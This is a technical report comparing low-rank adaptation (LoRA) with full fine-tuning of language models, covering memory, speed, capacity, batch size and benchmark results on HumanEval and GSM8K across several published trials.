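# Low-rank adaptation versus full fine-tuning: what each can teach a language model in mathematics and programming

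## How the two methods work and why they might differ

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers use it to make the model better at particular tasks, such as writing Python or solving mathematics problems. In full fine-tuning, training can change every number in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves those numbers unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. LoRA needs far less memory and has become the standard way to fine-tune large models cheaply.

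Researchers still disagree about whether LoRA teaches a model as much as full fine-tuning does. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA in its usual settings performed much worse than full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. A year later, *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells fine-tuning, reported that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on datasets of ordinary size when a few details are set correctly.

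### What each method changes

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of a few thousand numbers, then passes those lists through many layers. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication. A weight matrix W is a grid of numbers called weights. Multiplying an input list x by W gives an output list Wx, in which each number is a weighted sum of all the numbers in x. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) counts six such matrices in each layer of GPT-3. Four (query, key, value and output) belong to the attention module, which moves information between positions in the text. The other two form the feed-forward module, or MLP, which processes each position separately.

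During training, the model predicts the next token, and a loss function scores the error. The computer then calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Full fine-tuning repeats this process on the new data for all the weights. This changes each weight matrix W to W + ΔW, where ΔW can be any matrix.

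LoRA restricts ΔW. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W and writing the change as a product of two thin matrices. In the form now usual:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r is small, usually between 8 and 64. An input goes through the frozen W as before. It also goes through A, which reduces it to r numbers, and then through B, which expands those to d numbers. The model multiplies this second result by α/r and adds it to the first. Together, A and B are called the adapter, and the constant α controls how strongly the adapter affects the output relative to the frozen weights. The choices of α and the learning rate (the size of each training step) matter a good deal in practice.

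The product BA is a sum of r rank-one matrices, each of which measures the input along one direction and changes the output along one direction. A rank-16 adapter can therefore respond to at most 16 independent directions in its input.

Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Their product is then zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor.

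The user also chooses which matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and in most experiments just the query and value matrices. According to Biderman and colleagues, adapting all the matrices, including those in the MLP, has since become best practice.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a size found in models of about 7 billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning trains all of them. At rank 16, the adapter's matrices A and B hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of that total. The adapter grows in proportion to its rank, so at rank 256 it holds about 2.1 million numbers, or 12.5% of the total.

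### Memory, files and speed

Most of the memory in full fine-tuning holds values used to update the weights, rather than the weights themselves. Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. Biderman and colleagues count 16 bytes per weight: four for the weight, four for its gradient and eight for the averages. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 GB. Frozen weights need no gradients or averages and can be stored in a two-byte format, so the total falls to about 15 GB with an adapter 1% of the model's size.

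Those figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that take up more memory as the model processes more text at once. In the same team's measured runs, LoRA cut peak memory by about 40% at small batch sizes but only about 15% at large ones. A laboratory with eight GPUs can also split the 112 GB between them, at 14 GB each, so a 7-billion-parameter model fits with either method. For a 70-billion-parameter model, each GPU's share is 140 GB with full fine-tuning, more than an 80 GB card can hold, and 19 GB with LoRA.

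Adapters also take little storage. Using rank 4 on two matrices per layer of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file saved after fine-tuning from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred customised versions would take about 354 GB, including the base model, against 35 TB for a hundred full copies. Because all the versions share one frozen base, a single server can answer requests for many of them together. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters from one machine, and *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes commercial clusters that hold hundreds. A user who wants only one version can add BA into W after training, and the model then runs exactly as fast as the original.

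Speed is less clear. Thinking Machines Lab counts the operations for one N by N matrix and one token:

- Multiplying the input by W takes N² multiply-adds.
- Carrying the gradient back through W to the earlier layers takes another N².
- Computing the gradient for W itself takes N² more, which makes 3N² for full fine-tuning.

LoRA skips the gradient for W but adds 6Nr for the adapter, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr. For the 4096 by 4096 matrix, that is 67% of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) states that LoRA adds arithmetic in training. By this count, LoRA adds arithmetic to the forward pass, but it increases the total for training only when the rank exceeds N/6.

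LoRA requires less arithmetic than full fine-tuning, but it has not reliably been faster. Using a standard open-source implementation on eight H100 GPUs, Biderman and colleagues measured about 15% lower throughput for LoRA than for full fine-tuning at the same batch size. In *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, Ko (2025) timed smaller models on one A100. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, a forward and backward pass on sequences of 512 tokens took 222 milliseconds with LoRA and 177 milliseconds without it.

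Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *LoRAFusion*, traced the overhead to memory traffic. The thin multiplications involve little arithmetic, but each reads or writes very large arrays of activations, so the GPU spends its time waiting for data. In their profile, an adapted layer moved about 2.64 times as much data as the same frozen layer without an adapter, and merging some steps made the adapter code 1.27 times faster on average. On GPT-3, by contrast, Hu and colleagues saw throughput rise from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per GPU when they switched to LoRA. The time saved seems to depend on the model's size and the software at least as much as on the number of operations.

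### Where the low-rank idea came from

LoRA was based on the idea that fine-tuning changes a model in a simple way. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had studied how few numbers one can train and still get most of the benefit. They trained d numbers and used a fixed random projection to convert them into changes to all the model's weights. They estimated a task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest d that reached 90% of the full fine-tuning score.

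For RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million parameters, adjusting 207 numbers was enough to reach 90% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. A similar task with a hundred times as many training examples needed 774. The 90% bar is looser than it sounds, since 76.5% accuracy passes where full fine-tuning gets 85%. Harder tasks also had a higher intrinsic dimension, so the result may not carry over to programming.

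Inspired by this, Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change to each weight matrix has a low "intrinsic rank". Needing few numbers does not imply needing low rank, because a random projection of 200 numbers generally alters every matrix in all its directions at once.

Their experiments supported the hypothesis on the tasks they chose. On WikiSQL, which tests turning plain questions into database queries, GPT-3 scored 73.8% with full fine-tuning and 74.0% with LoRA, a difference within the noise. On MNLI, which tests judging whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 89.5% with full fine-tuning and 91.6% with LoRA. LoRA also scored higher on SAMSum, a set of conversations to summarise. Raising the rank hardly helped. With query and value matrices adapted, WikiSQL accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64.

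WikiSQL is the closest of these to programming, but it covers only a narrow kind. Biderman and colleagues call classification tasks such as MNLI "quite trivial" for current models, and they doubt that low rank suffices on harder ones. Hu and colleagues had already written in a footnote that they did not expect a small rank to work for every task. Their example was a task in a language other than the one used in pretraining, where retraining the whole model could certainly do better.

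### Training regimes and benchmarks

The later experiments fall into three regimes, which differ greatly in how much they ask a model to absorb.

In continued pretraining, the model trains on billions of tokens of raw text or code from a new domain, with the same next-token objective as before. Biderman and colleagues did one set of runs on Python files from GitHub and another on mathematical web pages, using up to 20 billion tokens in each.

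Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of prompts and answers, usually totaling tens to hundreds of millions of tokens. "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" used a programming set of 73 million tokens and a mathematics set of 103 million tokens, which contained 395,000 questions with worked solutions.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely. The model is given no solution to imitate, and the only feedback on an attempt of several thousand tokens may be whether its final answer was right.

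This report uses two benchmarks throughout. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. Each problem gives the opening line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. An easy one asks for a list with every element increased by one. The model writes the body, and the answer counts as correct only if it passes all the unit tests, which average 7.7 per problem.

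The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n sampled attempts are correct, the estimate for one problem is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all problems. When Chen and colleagues introduced the test, their model Codex scored 28.8% and GPT-3 scored zero.

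*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. In one, the solver must work out the cost per quart of a batch of ratatouille from the weights and prices of its vegetables. Biderman and colleagues scored models on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems by whether the final answer was right.

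Both tests have long been too easy for the strongest current models, but they still separate models small enough that researchers can afford to fine-tune them in full. HumanEval has so few problems that each is worth 0.6 of a percentage point. The choice of problems alone gives a score near 50% a standard error of about four points, so a gap of a point or two between methods means little.

### Three explanations for a shortfall

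Suppose LoRA ends up with a lower score than full fine-tuning on the same data. The debate often merges three possible reasons.

One reason LoRA might fall short of full fine-tuning is limited expressivity, meaning that no choice of A and B at the given rank produces the desired behaviour, however good the training. This limit loosens as the rank grows. Hu and colleagues point out that LoRA applied to every weight matrix roughly recovers the expressivity of full fine-tuning once r reaches the full rank of the weights.

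An adapter's capacity limits how much it can learn. It might be able to encode the correct use of any one function in a programming library but lack the room to encode ten thousand of them. Whether it has enough room depends on how much there is to learn, so the same adapter could be large enough for instruction tuning but too small for continued pretraining.

LoRA may also fall short because training doesn't find good values of A and B in the steps available, even when the rank is more than high enough for them to exist. One reason to suspect this is that LoRA's first step differs from that of full fine-tuning. Let G be the gradient for W, η the learning rate and s = α/r. A plain gradient step in full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG, while LoRA's first step, which moves only B, changes it by −ηs²GAᵀA. The adapter is therefore what He and colleagues call a "gradient compressor". A squeezes the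 gradient into r dimensions and expands it again, and whatever falls outside those dimensions is lost. A starts out random, so the dimensions are random too. A improves later, but changes to it have little effect until B has grown away from zero. Thinking Machines Lab found one symptom of such a problem. In some settings, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when each step averaged over a large batch of examples, and a higher rank did not close the gap.

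Better settings can fix a failure of training without enlarging the adapter, while a shortage of capacity calls for more parameters or less data. Raising the rank is a poor way to tell the explanations apart because it increases both what the adapter can express and how much it can store, and also makes AᵀA a less lossy filter on the gradient.

### Two meanings of regularisation

The restriction on ΔW might also be useful. People who say so call LoRA a regulariser, and they can mean either of two things.

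In the textbook sense, regularisation limits overfitting, where a model fits quirks of its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same kind. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that a lower intrinsic dimension was associated with a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Li and colleagues note that LoRA can beat full fine-tuning when full fine-tuning overfits. Testing whether LoRA regularises in this sense requires new problems from the target domain.

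The other sense concerns forgetting, the loss of abilities that the base model had outside that domain. The constraint is supposed to limit this loss by keeping the fine-tuned model close to the base model. The evidence has to come from unrelated tasks, such as common-sense questions for a model that has just been trained on code.

Overfitting and forgetting can each happen without the other. A model could train on 20 billion tokens of Python without overfitting and write better Python, but forget much of its everyday English. Another could memorise a few hundred algebra problems and fail on new ones, but keep everything else it knew.

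## Benchmark trials on code and mathematics

LoRA had fallen behind full fine-tuning in several trials before Biderman and colleagues published theirs. Most of the earlier trials tested several parameter-efficient methods, which train only a small number of a model's weights. LoRA was usually among the best of these methods, and how far it fell short of full fine-tuning depended on the task and the amount of training data.

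### Earlier comparisons

He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, compared the methods on four tasks. On two classification tasks, LoRA came within half a point of full fine-tuning while training 0.5% as many weights. On two harder tasks that required writing text, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning even with 7.2% as many weights. For one-sentence news summaries, it scored 21.29 against 21.94 on ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs a summary shares with a reference. For English to Romanian translation, it scored 36.8 against 37.3 on BLEU, a similar measure.

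These gaps are small, and the baseline was uncertain because the team could not reproduce the best published summarisation score for full fine-tuning, 22.27. They also built a combined adapter of a different design, which trained 6.7% as many weights and scored 21.90 and 37.5, so training few weights does not by itself explain the lag.

In *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) grouped 12 language-understanding tasks by training set size and repeated each run 10 or 20 times. With fewer than 1,000 examples, LoRA averaged 70.6 and full fine-tuning 62.7. LoRA trailed by 77.9 to 79.8 with 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and by 90.6 to 91.3 with more than 10,000. It led on the small datasets largely because full fine-tuning failed to learn. On COPA, where the model picks one of two answers, full fine-tuning scored 54.7%, barely better than guessing.

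*Delta Tuning* (2022) tested both methods on more than 100 tasks with T5-base, a small model from Google. Full fine-tuning averaged 67.96 and LoRA 66.06, but the gap varied widely by task. The two methods tied on many easy grammar tests, but full fine-tuning scored 23.5 to LoRA's 3.8 on FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, and 70.3 to 35.0 on a test of common-sense facts from the ConceptNet database. Both of these tasks depend on stored facts, so an adapter that was too small could explain the gap. LoRA had only rank 8, on the query and value matrices, which came to 0.38% of the model's weights.

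Unlike the studies that found a shortfall, *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) reported that LoRA and an older kind of adapter consistently matched full fine-tuning with little or no adjustment of settings. They were the only parameter-efficient methods in the paper that did.

In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported the first large gaps in mathematics and programming. They trained Meta's open Llama 2 models on Tülu-v2-mix, a collection of 326,154 examples of conversation, reasoning, code and other material. Instead of plain LoRA, they used QLoRA, which compresses the frozen weights to save more memory. The table gives their scores in percent. The HumanEval figures are pass@10, so they are higher than pass@1 figures would be.

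| Model size | GSM8K: base | GSM8K: QLoRA | GSM8K: full | HumanEval: base | HumanEval: QLoRA | HumanEval: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 12.0 | 20.5 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 31.7 | 36.9 |
| 13 billion | 25.0 | 36.0 | 46.0 | 32.5 | 39.1 | 49.0 |
| 70 billion | 55.5 | 64.5 | 73.0 | 60.1 | 66.9 | 68.5 |

Ivison and colleagues noted that the average gap across all their tests shrank as the models grew, and suggested that QLoRA might catch up at still larger sizes. The gap shrank partly because larger models have less left to learn. On GSM8K, QLoRA achieved 39% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model at 7 billion parameters, 52% at 13 billion and 51% at 70 billion. They took their QLoRA settings from an earlier paper, so poor tuning could also explain some of the gap.

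In *Astraios*, Zhuo, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) looked only at code. They tuned StarCoder models of four sizes with six parameter-efficient methods and with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did best overall, but LoRA, which trained about 0.1% as many weights, was close behind on the largest model, with 16 billion parameters. On that model, LoRA scored 38.1% at writing Python functions and 27.5% at repairing faulty ones, against 38.5% and 29.9% for full fine-tuning.

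That near-tie is weak evidence of how much each method could eventually teach. Training lasted only 200 steps. Full fine-tuning used one fixed learning rate, and all the other methods used another that was a hundred times higher. The loss under full fine-tuning was still falling when training stopped, while the other methods showed no clear downward trend.

### How the 2024 trial worked

Biderman and colleagues wanted to give LoRA a fair chance on harder material. They used one base model throughout, Llama-2-7B, with two datasets for continued pretraining and two for instruction tuning:

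- StarCoder-Python supplied the Python files for continued pretraining.
- OpenWebMath supplied the mathematical web pages. It has only 14.7 billion tokens, so the longest runs repeated some of it to reach 20 billion.
- Magicoder-Evol-Instruct-110K was the programming set for instruction tuning. Its creators repeatedly asked GPT-4 to make a set of programming questions harder.
- MetaMathQA was the mathematics set for instruction tuning. Its creators used GPT-3.5 to reword problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a harder collection, and to write extra solutions.

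On each dataset, the team compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. The adapters covered all the weight matrices in every layer, and α was always twice the rank. For HumanEval, each model generated 50 answers to every problem.

To measure how quickly each method learned, the team also compared training runs of different lengths. A run normally ends with a cooldown, in which the learning rate drops towards zero. A model saved halfway through a long run has not had its cooldown, so it can look worse than one that has finished a short run. For instruction tuning, the team therefore trained separate models for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs (passes through the dataset). For continued pretraining, where separate runs would have taken far more compute, they trained once on 20 billion tokens. Then, for each of seven shorter durations, they went back to a saved checkpoint and ran a cooldown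 over the last fifth of that duration.

"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" reports a search for the best learning rate for each method. In the results shown for instruction tuning, LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The search looks less thorough for continued pretraining, where the listed settings give both methods the same rate for code and LoRA a rate four times higher for mathematics. Better tuning might therefore improve LoRA's results in continued pretraining.

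### What the models learned

The next table gives each method's best score, in percent, across all training lengths. The exceptions are ranks 16 and 64 in code instruction tuning, whose scores are from four epochs.

| Method | Code, continued pretraining (HumanEval) | Mathematics, continued pretraining (GSM8K) | Code, instruction tuning (HumanEval) | Mathematics, instruction tuning (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
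| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2 | 16.5 | 35.8 | 58.0 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6 | 17.9 | 41.7 | 62.4 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 49.8 | 63.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.3 | 29.3 | 49.7 | 64.2 |

In instruction tuning, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, with differences of 0.1 points on code and 0.8 on mathematics, both within the noise. Lower ranks did not match full fine-tuning on code. Rank 16, a common choice in practice, was 14 points behind, or about 23 of HumanEval's 164 problems. On mathematics, rank 64 came within two points, and rank 16 was six behind.

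LoRA also needed more passes through the mathematics data. Full fine-tuning reached 64.1% after two epochs, while rank 256 took eight to reach its best score of 63.4%. On code, however, rank 256 peaked at four epochs and full fine-tuning at eight.

No rank was enough in continued pretraining. The scores in percent for rank 256 and full fine-tuning developed as follows:

| Billions of tokens | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
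|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, rank 256 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 20.8 | 21.1 | 22.4 |
| Code, full fine-tuning | 17.2 | 21.8 | 25.8 | 25.5 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics, rank 256 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 20.2 |
| Mathematics, full fine-tuning | 16.5 | 22.4 | 23.8 | 28.3 | 29.3 |

The mathematics result is stronger than the programming result. The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning kept widening, and at 20 billion tokens it equaled about 120 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Llama-2-7B scored 14.5% before this training, so LoRA at its best achieved about 40% of full fine-tuning's improvement. At rank 16, LoRA ended at 15.8%, a gain of only 1.3 percentage points.

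On code, low-rank adaptation at rank 256 needed all 20 billion tokens to do about as well as full fine-tuning did with 4 billion. Biderman and colleagues write that the gap on code grew with more data, which is true for rank 16. For rank 256, the gap was widest at 4 billion tokens, at 5.9 points, and had narrowed to 3.9 by the end. That final gap is only about six HumanEval problems, which would be weak evidence by itself, but full fine-tuning was ahead at all eight training lengths. So consistent a lead is unlikely to be chance, even though the eight results come from the same long runs and are not fully independent.

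Both methods scored far higher after instruction tuning than after continued pretraining, although the instruction sets are less than a hundredth the size of the continued pretraining data. The scores are probably higher because the instruction sets resemble the tests. MetaMathQA, for example, consists largely of reworded GSM8K training problems, so a model tuned on it is trained on the same kind of question that the test contains.

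### Many attempts and mixed data

Pass@1 gives almost no credit to a model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts, even though that model has some relevant ability, so it can miss differences that appear when models get many tries. Biderman and colleagues therefore sampled 256 answers to each HumanEval problem from the code models after four epochs of instruction tuning, and calculated pass@k for k up to 256. They raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 0.2 to 0.8.

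The paper's main text and appendix describe the outcome differently. According to the main text, full fine-tuning beat rank 256 when k was below 64, and the two were equal from k = 64 on. According to the appendix, full fine-tuning was better at every k. In both accounts, full fine-tuning led at small k and its lead shrank as k grew.

Full fine-tuning's lead at k = 1 is surprising, because LoRA had led the same comparison by 49.8% to 47.0% at the lower temperature. At this level of performance, sampling temperature can change which method looks better.

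The team also tried Tülu-v2-mix, which Ivison and colleagues had used, and LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. LoRA's best GSM8K score was 33.5%, at rank 256, and full fine-tuning's was 32.4%. On MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 academic subjects, LoRA's best score was 50.9%, at rank 64, and full fine-tuning's was 50.7%. On a conversation test graded by GPT-4, every LoRA model was within one standard error of full fine-tuning, though the test has only 80 questions. LoRA generally needed four epochs to reach its best results, and full fine-tuning needed two. Rank 16 was good enough for conversation but reached only 28.0% on GSM8K.

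In the earlier trial, with the same data and the same 7-billion-parameter model, Ivison and colleagues had found QLoRA 13.5 points behind full fine-tuning on GSM8K. Their full fine-tuning score, 34.0%, was close to the later team's 32.4%, so the gap closed nearly entirely because the adapter scored higher. The later team did not compress the frozen weights, searched for a learning rate, tried several ranks and trained for up to six epochs. The two trials can't show which of these changes mattered most, but they show that the earlier gap was not an unavoidable result of low rank. The later team did not run HumanEval on these models, so its finding of parity covers mathematics and general knowledge but not programming.

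### Is code further from what the model already knew?

In instruction tuning, low-rank adaptation at rank 64 nearly matched full fine-tuning on mathematics but not on code. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems in English are closer to the text Llama 2 was pretrained on, so the model has to change less and a lower rank is enough.

The idea is plausible but thinly supported. The team used a classifier that labelled 99.7% of OpenWebMath as English. They also found that the model lost the least general ability when trained on that dataset, as one would expect if the material were familiar. However, they did not measure how much any of the datasets differs from the pretraining data. One simple way would be to compare the base model's loss on each dataset before training, since unfamiliar text is harder to predict.

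The paper's own continued pretraining results also fit poorly with the idea that mathematical English needs only a small change to the model. If that were true, low ranks should have done well on OpenWebMath, but ranks 16 and 64 barely improved on the base model's GSM8K score, and rank 256 was further behind full fine-tuning than it was on code.

A difference in variety between the instruction sets could also explain the pattern. MetaMathQA contains many versions of the same underlying problems, so it may hold much less new information than one would expect from its 103 million tokens. Magicoder's questions may be more varied. If so, a small adapter would be enough for MetaMathQA because there is less to learn, whether or not the material is familiar.

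### Limits of the trial

The separate results for code and mathematics above all come from one 2023 model, Llama-2-7B. It was weak at both, so it had a lot of room to improve. A current model of the same size has seen far more code and mathematics in pretraining, so fine-tuning may have less to add. The team left open whether the gap between low-rank adaptation and full fine-tuning changes with model size.

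The experiments also included only one model for each combination of method, dataset and duration. Repeated runs with different random seeds would show how much scores vary by chance. Picking the best of several training lengths by test score also biases the results upward, although it affects both methods.

The benchmarks cover a narrow part of what the models trained on. For example, one file in StarCoder-Python contains functions that call the API of Gitee, a code-hosting service. A model could learn that API perfectly without improving its score on HumanEval, which tests the ability to write short, self-contained functions. Accuracy also ignores partial progress, since a nearly correct answer scores the same as nonsense. Loss on held-out text from the training domain avoids both problems because every token contributes to it. It can therefore reveal much smaller differences between methods,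 although a lower loss does not always mean more correct answers.

### Trials with newer models

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) uses loss to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All three researchers work at Baseten, an AI infrastructure company, and their four datasets came from its customers. They trained on 5,000 examples from each dataset for one epoch, applied LoRA at rank 64 to all the weight matrices, and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

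Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss than LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model. A benchmark with 164 problems would probably have missed a difference of that size. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, LoRA achieved 97% to 100% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

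This is good evidence that a well-tuned adapter loses little on small supervised datasets, and it comes from newer and often larger models than Llama-2-7B. It tells us less about code and mathematics, because the customers' tasks concerned security, leasing, support and documents, and 5,000 examples give an adapter much less to learn than the 395,000 in MetaMathQA. O'Neill and colleagues also report that, at default settings, loss fell faster with model size under full fine-tuning than under LoRA, which is some evidence against the earlier suggestion that LoRA catches up as models grow.

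*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) includes a smaller check on mathematics. The main experiments used LoRA at rank 16 to compare two kinds of training problem: those that share a reasoning approach with the test problems, and those that share only their topic. The researchers then repeated the comparison with full fine-tuning on five models. They measured how many percentage points better the models did after training on a shared approach:

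| Model | LoRA, rank 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16.5 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.4 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.6 | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.1 | 0.5 |

Without Mistral, whose full fine-tuning run did not converge, LoRA averages 12.0 points and full fine-tuning averages 11.1. Neither method is consistently ahead. The figures measure how much more one kind of training data helps than another, so similar averages do not prove that the two methods reached similar accuracy. The researchers also ran full fine-tuning with only one random seed. A comparison based on the Mistral run alone would have made LoRA look far superior.

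Other recent work on these benchmarks mostly leaves out full fine-tuning. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) and the survey of variants by He and colleagues compare plain LoRA with modified versions of it. In both, plain LoRA did about as well as most variants, or better, once each method had a suitable learning rate. The survey's tests included GSM8K and HumanEval, with 100,000 training examples for the code runs.

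The newer results agree with the 2024 trial on instruction tuning, where a large enough adapter with good settings nearly matches full fine-tuning. None of them involves continued pretraining on billions of tokens, where LoRA fell furthest behind on Llama-2-7B.

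## Measuring how much an adapter can hold

A low benchmark score doesn't show whether an adapter ran out of capacity or trained badly. If capacity is the limit, a small adapter should keep up with full fine-tuning at first and fall behind at a predictable point, once it has stored about as much as it can. A larger adapter should fall behind later. One group of researchers looked for this pattern in training curves, and another measured directly how many bits an adapter can store.

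### Loss curves at different ranks

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published supervised experiments comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. The team trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass through either Tulu3, an instruction-following dataset, or part of OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset.

The team measured log loss rather than benchmark scores. A token has a loss of one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, two bits at 1/4 and ten bits at 1/1024. The log loss is the average of these losses over all the tokens. Researchers usually report it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

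The team tried a range of learning rates for every rank, model and dataset so that poor settings would not distort the comparison. Their curves show the lowest loss that any of those learning rates had reached at each step.

Full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA had nearly the same loss curve, in which each doubling of the number of steps lowered the loss by about the same amount. Lower-rank adapters followed that curve at first, but then their loss began to fall more slowly. The lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

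Thinking Machines Lab concludes that learning slows when an adapter runs out of capacity. The effect of rank alone would not show this, because rank changes more than capacity, but the timing of the slowdown is better evidence. If low-rank adapters simply trained badly, they should lag from the start, but the early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the team worried a bug had made the code ignore the rank. Limited expressivity could still explain the slowdown, since the easy early improvements might need fewer directions than the later ones.

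High-rank LoRA did not match full fine-tuning exactly. On a 1-billion-parameter model, it did better on one dataset and worse on the other, and the team thinks these differences may be random variation.

The team uses the term "low-regret regime" for the combinations of dataset size and adapter size at which LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning. To be in this regime, the adapter must cover all the layers, especially the MLP layers, and have more trainable parameters than there is information to learn. The team believes that most fine-tuning after pretraining falls within this regime, but says it cannot yet predict exactly where it ends.

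### Large batches

In these experiments, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 as the batch size grew. The gap was small at a batch size of 32 and shrank during training, but at large batch sizes it lasted to the end. Raising the rank did not help, so a lack of capacity can't be the cause. Thinking Machines Lab suspects that the product BA is harder to train than a single matrix W.

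Larger batches also mean fewer updates. One pass through 10,000 examples gives 312 updates at a batch size of 32 but 39 at a batch size of 256. Fewer updates may hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, because A learns little until B has grown.

Two later papers also found that large batches hurt LoRA. In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA and chose the best learning rate for each batch size. Accuracy on GSM8K varied by more than 10 percentage points across batch sizes. It peaked at an intermediate size, and this pattern barely changed between ranks 32 and 256. Larger batches worked better when the training set was larger, as one would expect if the number of updates matters. In *Learning Rate Matters*, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model reached about 20% on mathematics at batch sizes up to 128, but its best score declined at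 sizes of 256 and above.

Those two experiments compare LoRA with its variants, so they don't show whether large batches hurt LoRA more than they hurt full fine-tuning. The penalty may not matter much in practice. Both methods had their lowest loss at small batch sizes in Thinking Machines Lab's runs, so users have little reason other than speed to choose a large one.

### Attention layers and MLP layers

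Thinking Machines Lab found that adapting only the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues and many later researchers did, performs considerably worse than adapting the MLP layers, even when the adapters are about the same size. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-128 adapter on the MLP layers (about 240 million parameters) reached a clearly lower loss than a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers (about 250 million). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no further improvement. The team saw the same pattern on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Attention-only adapters also learned more slowly on a dataset too small to exceed their capacity.

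The team explains this with an approximation that holds for small amounts of fine-tuning. When the model takes a training step on one token, the effect on its prediction of another token depends on the dot product of the two tokens' gradients, which measures how well they line up. The dot product is a sum over all the trainable weights, so the MLP layers, which have the most weights in these models, contribute most. An adapter on every layer roughly preserves the dot products of full fine-tuning, so the model learns in a similar way, but an adapter on the attention layers alone leaves out most of the sum.

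### Outside checks

Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in these results. Its fine-tuning service, Tinker, supports LoRA but not full fine-tuning, according to the company's *LoRA Primer*. The company announced Tinker, its first product, the same week it published the LoRA experiments, according to a post from the time, *Bluesky Thread* (2025). This is no reason to reject the measurements, but it makes independent checks more valuable.

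The closest copy of the supervised experiments is small. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* describes training Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on 6,400 examples of human-written instructions and answers, with a separate search for the best learning rate in each row of this table:

| Trained weights | Test loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| All weights (full fine-tuning) | 1.8457 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 256 | 1.8457 |
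| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 1.8473 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 1.8489 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 256 | 1.8491 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 256 | 1.8548 |

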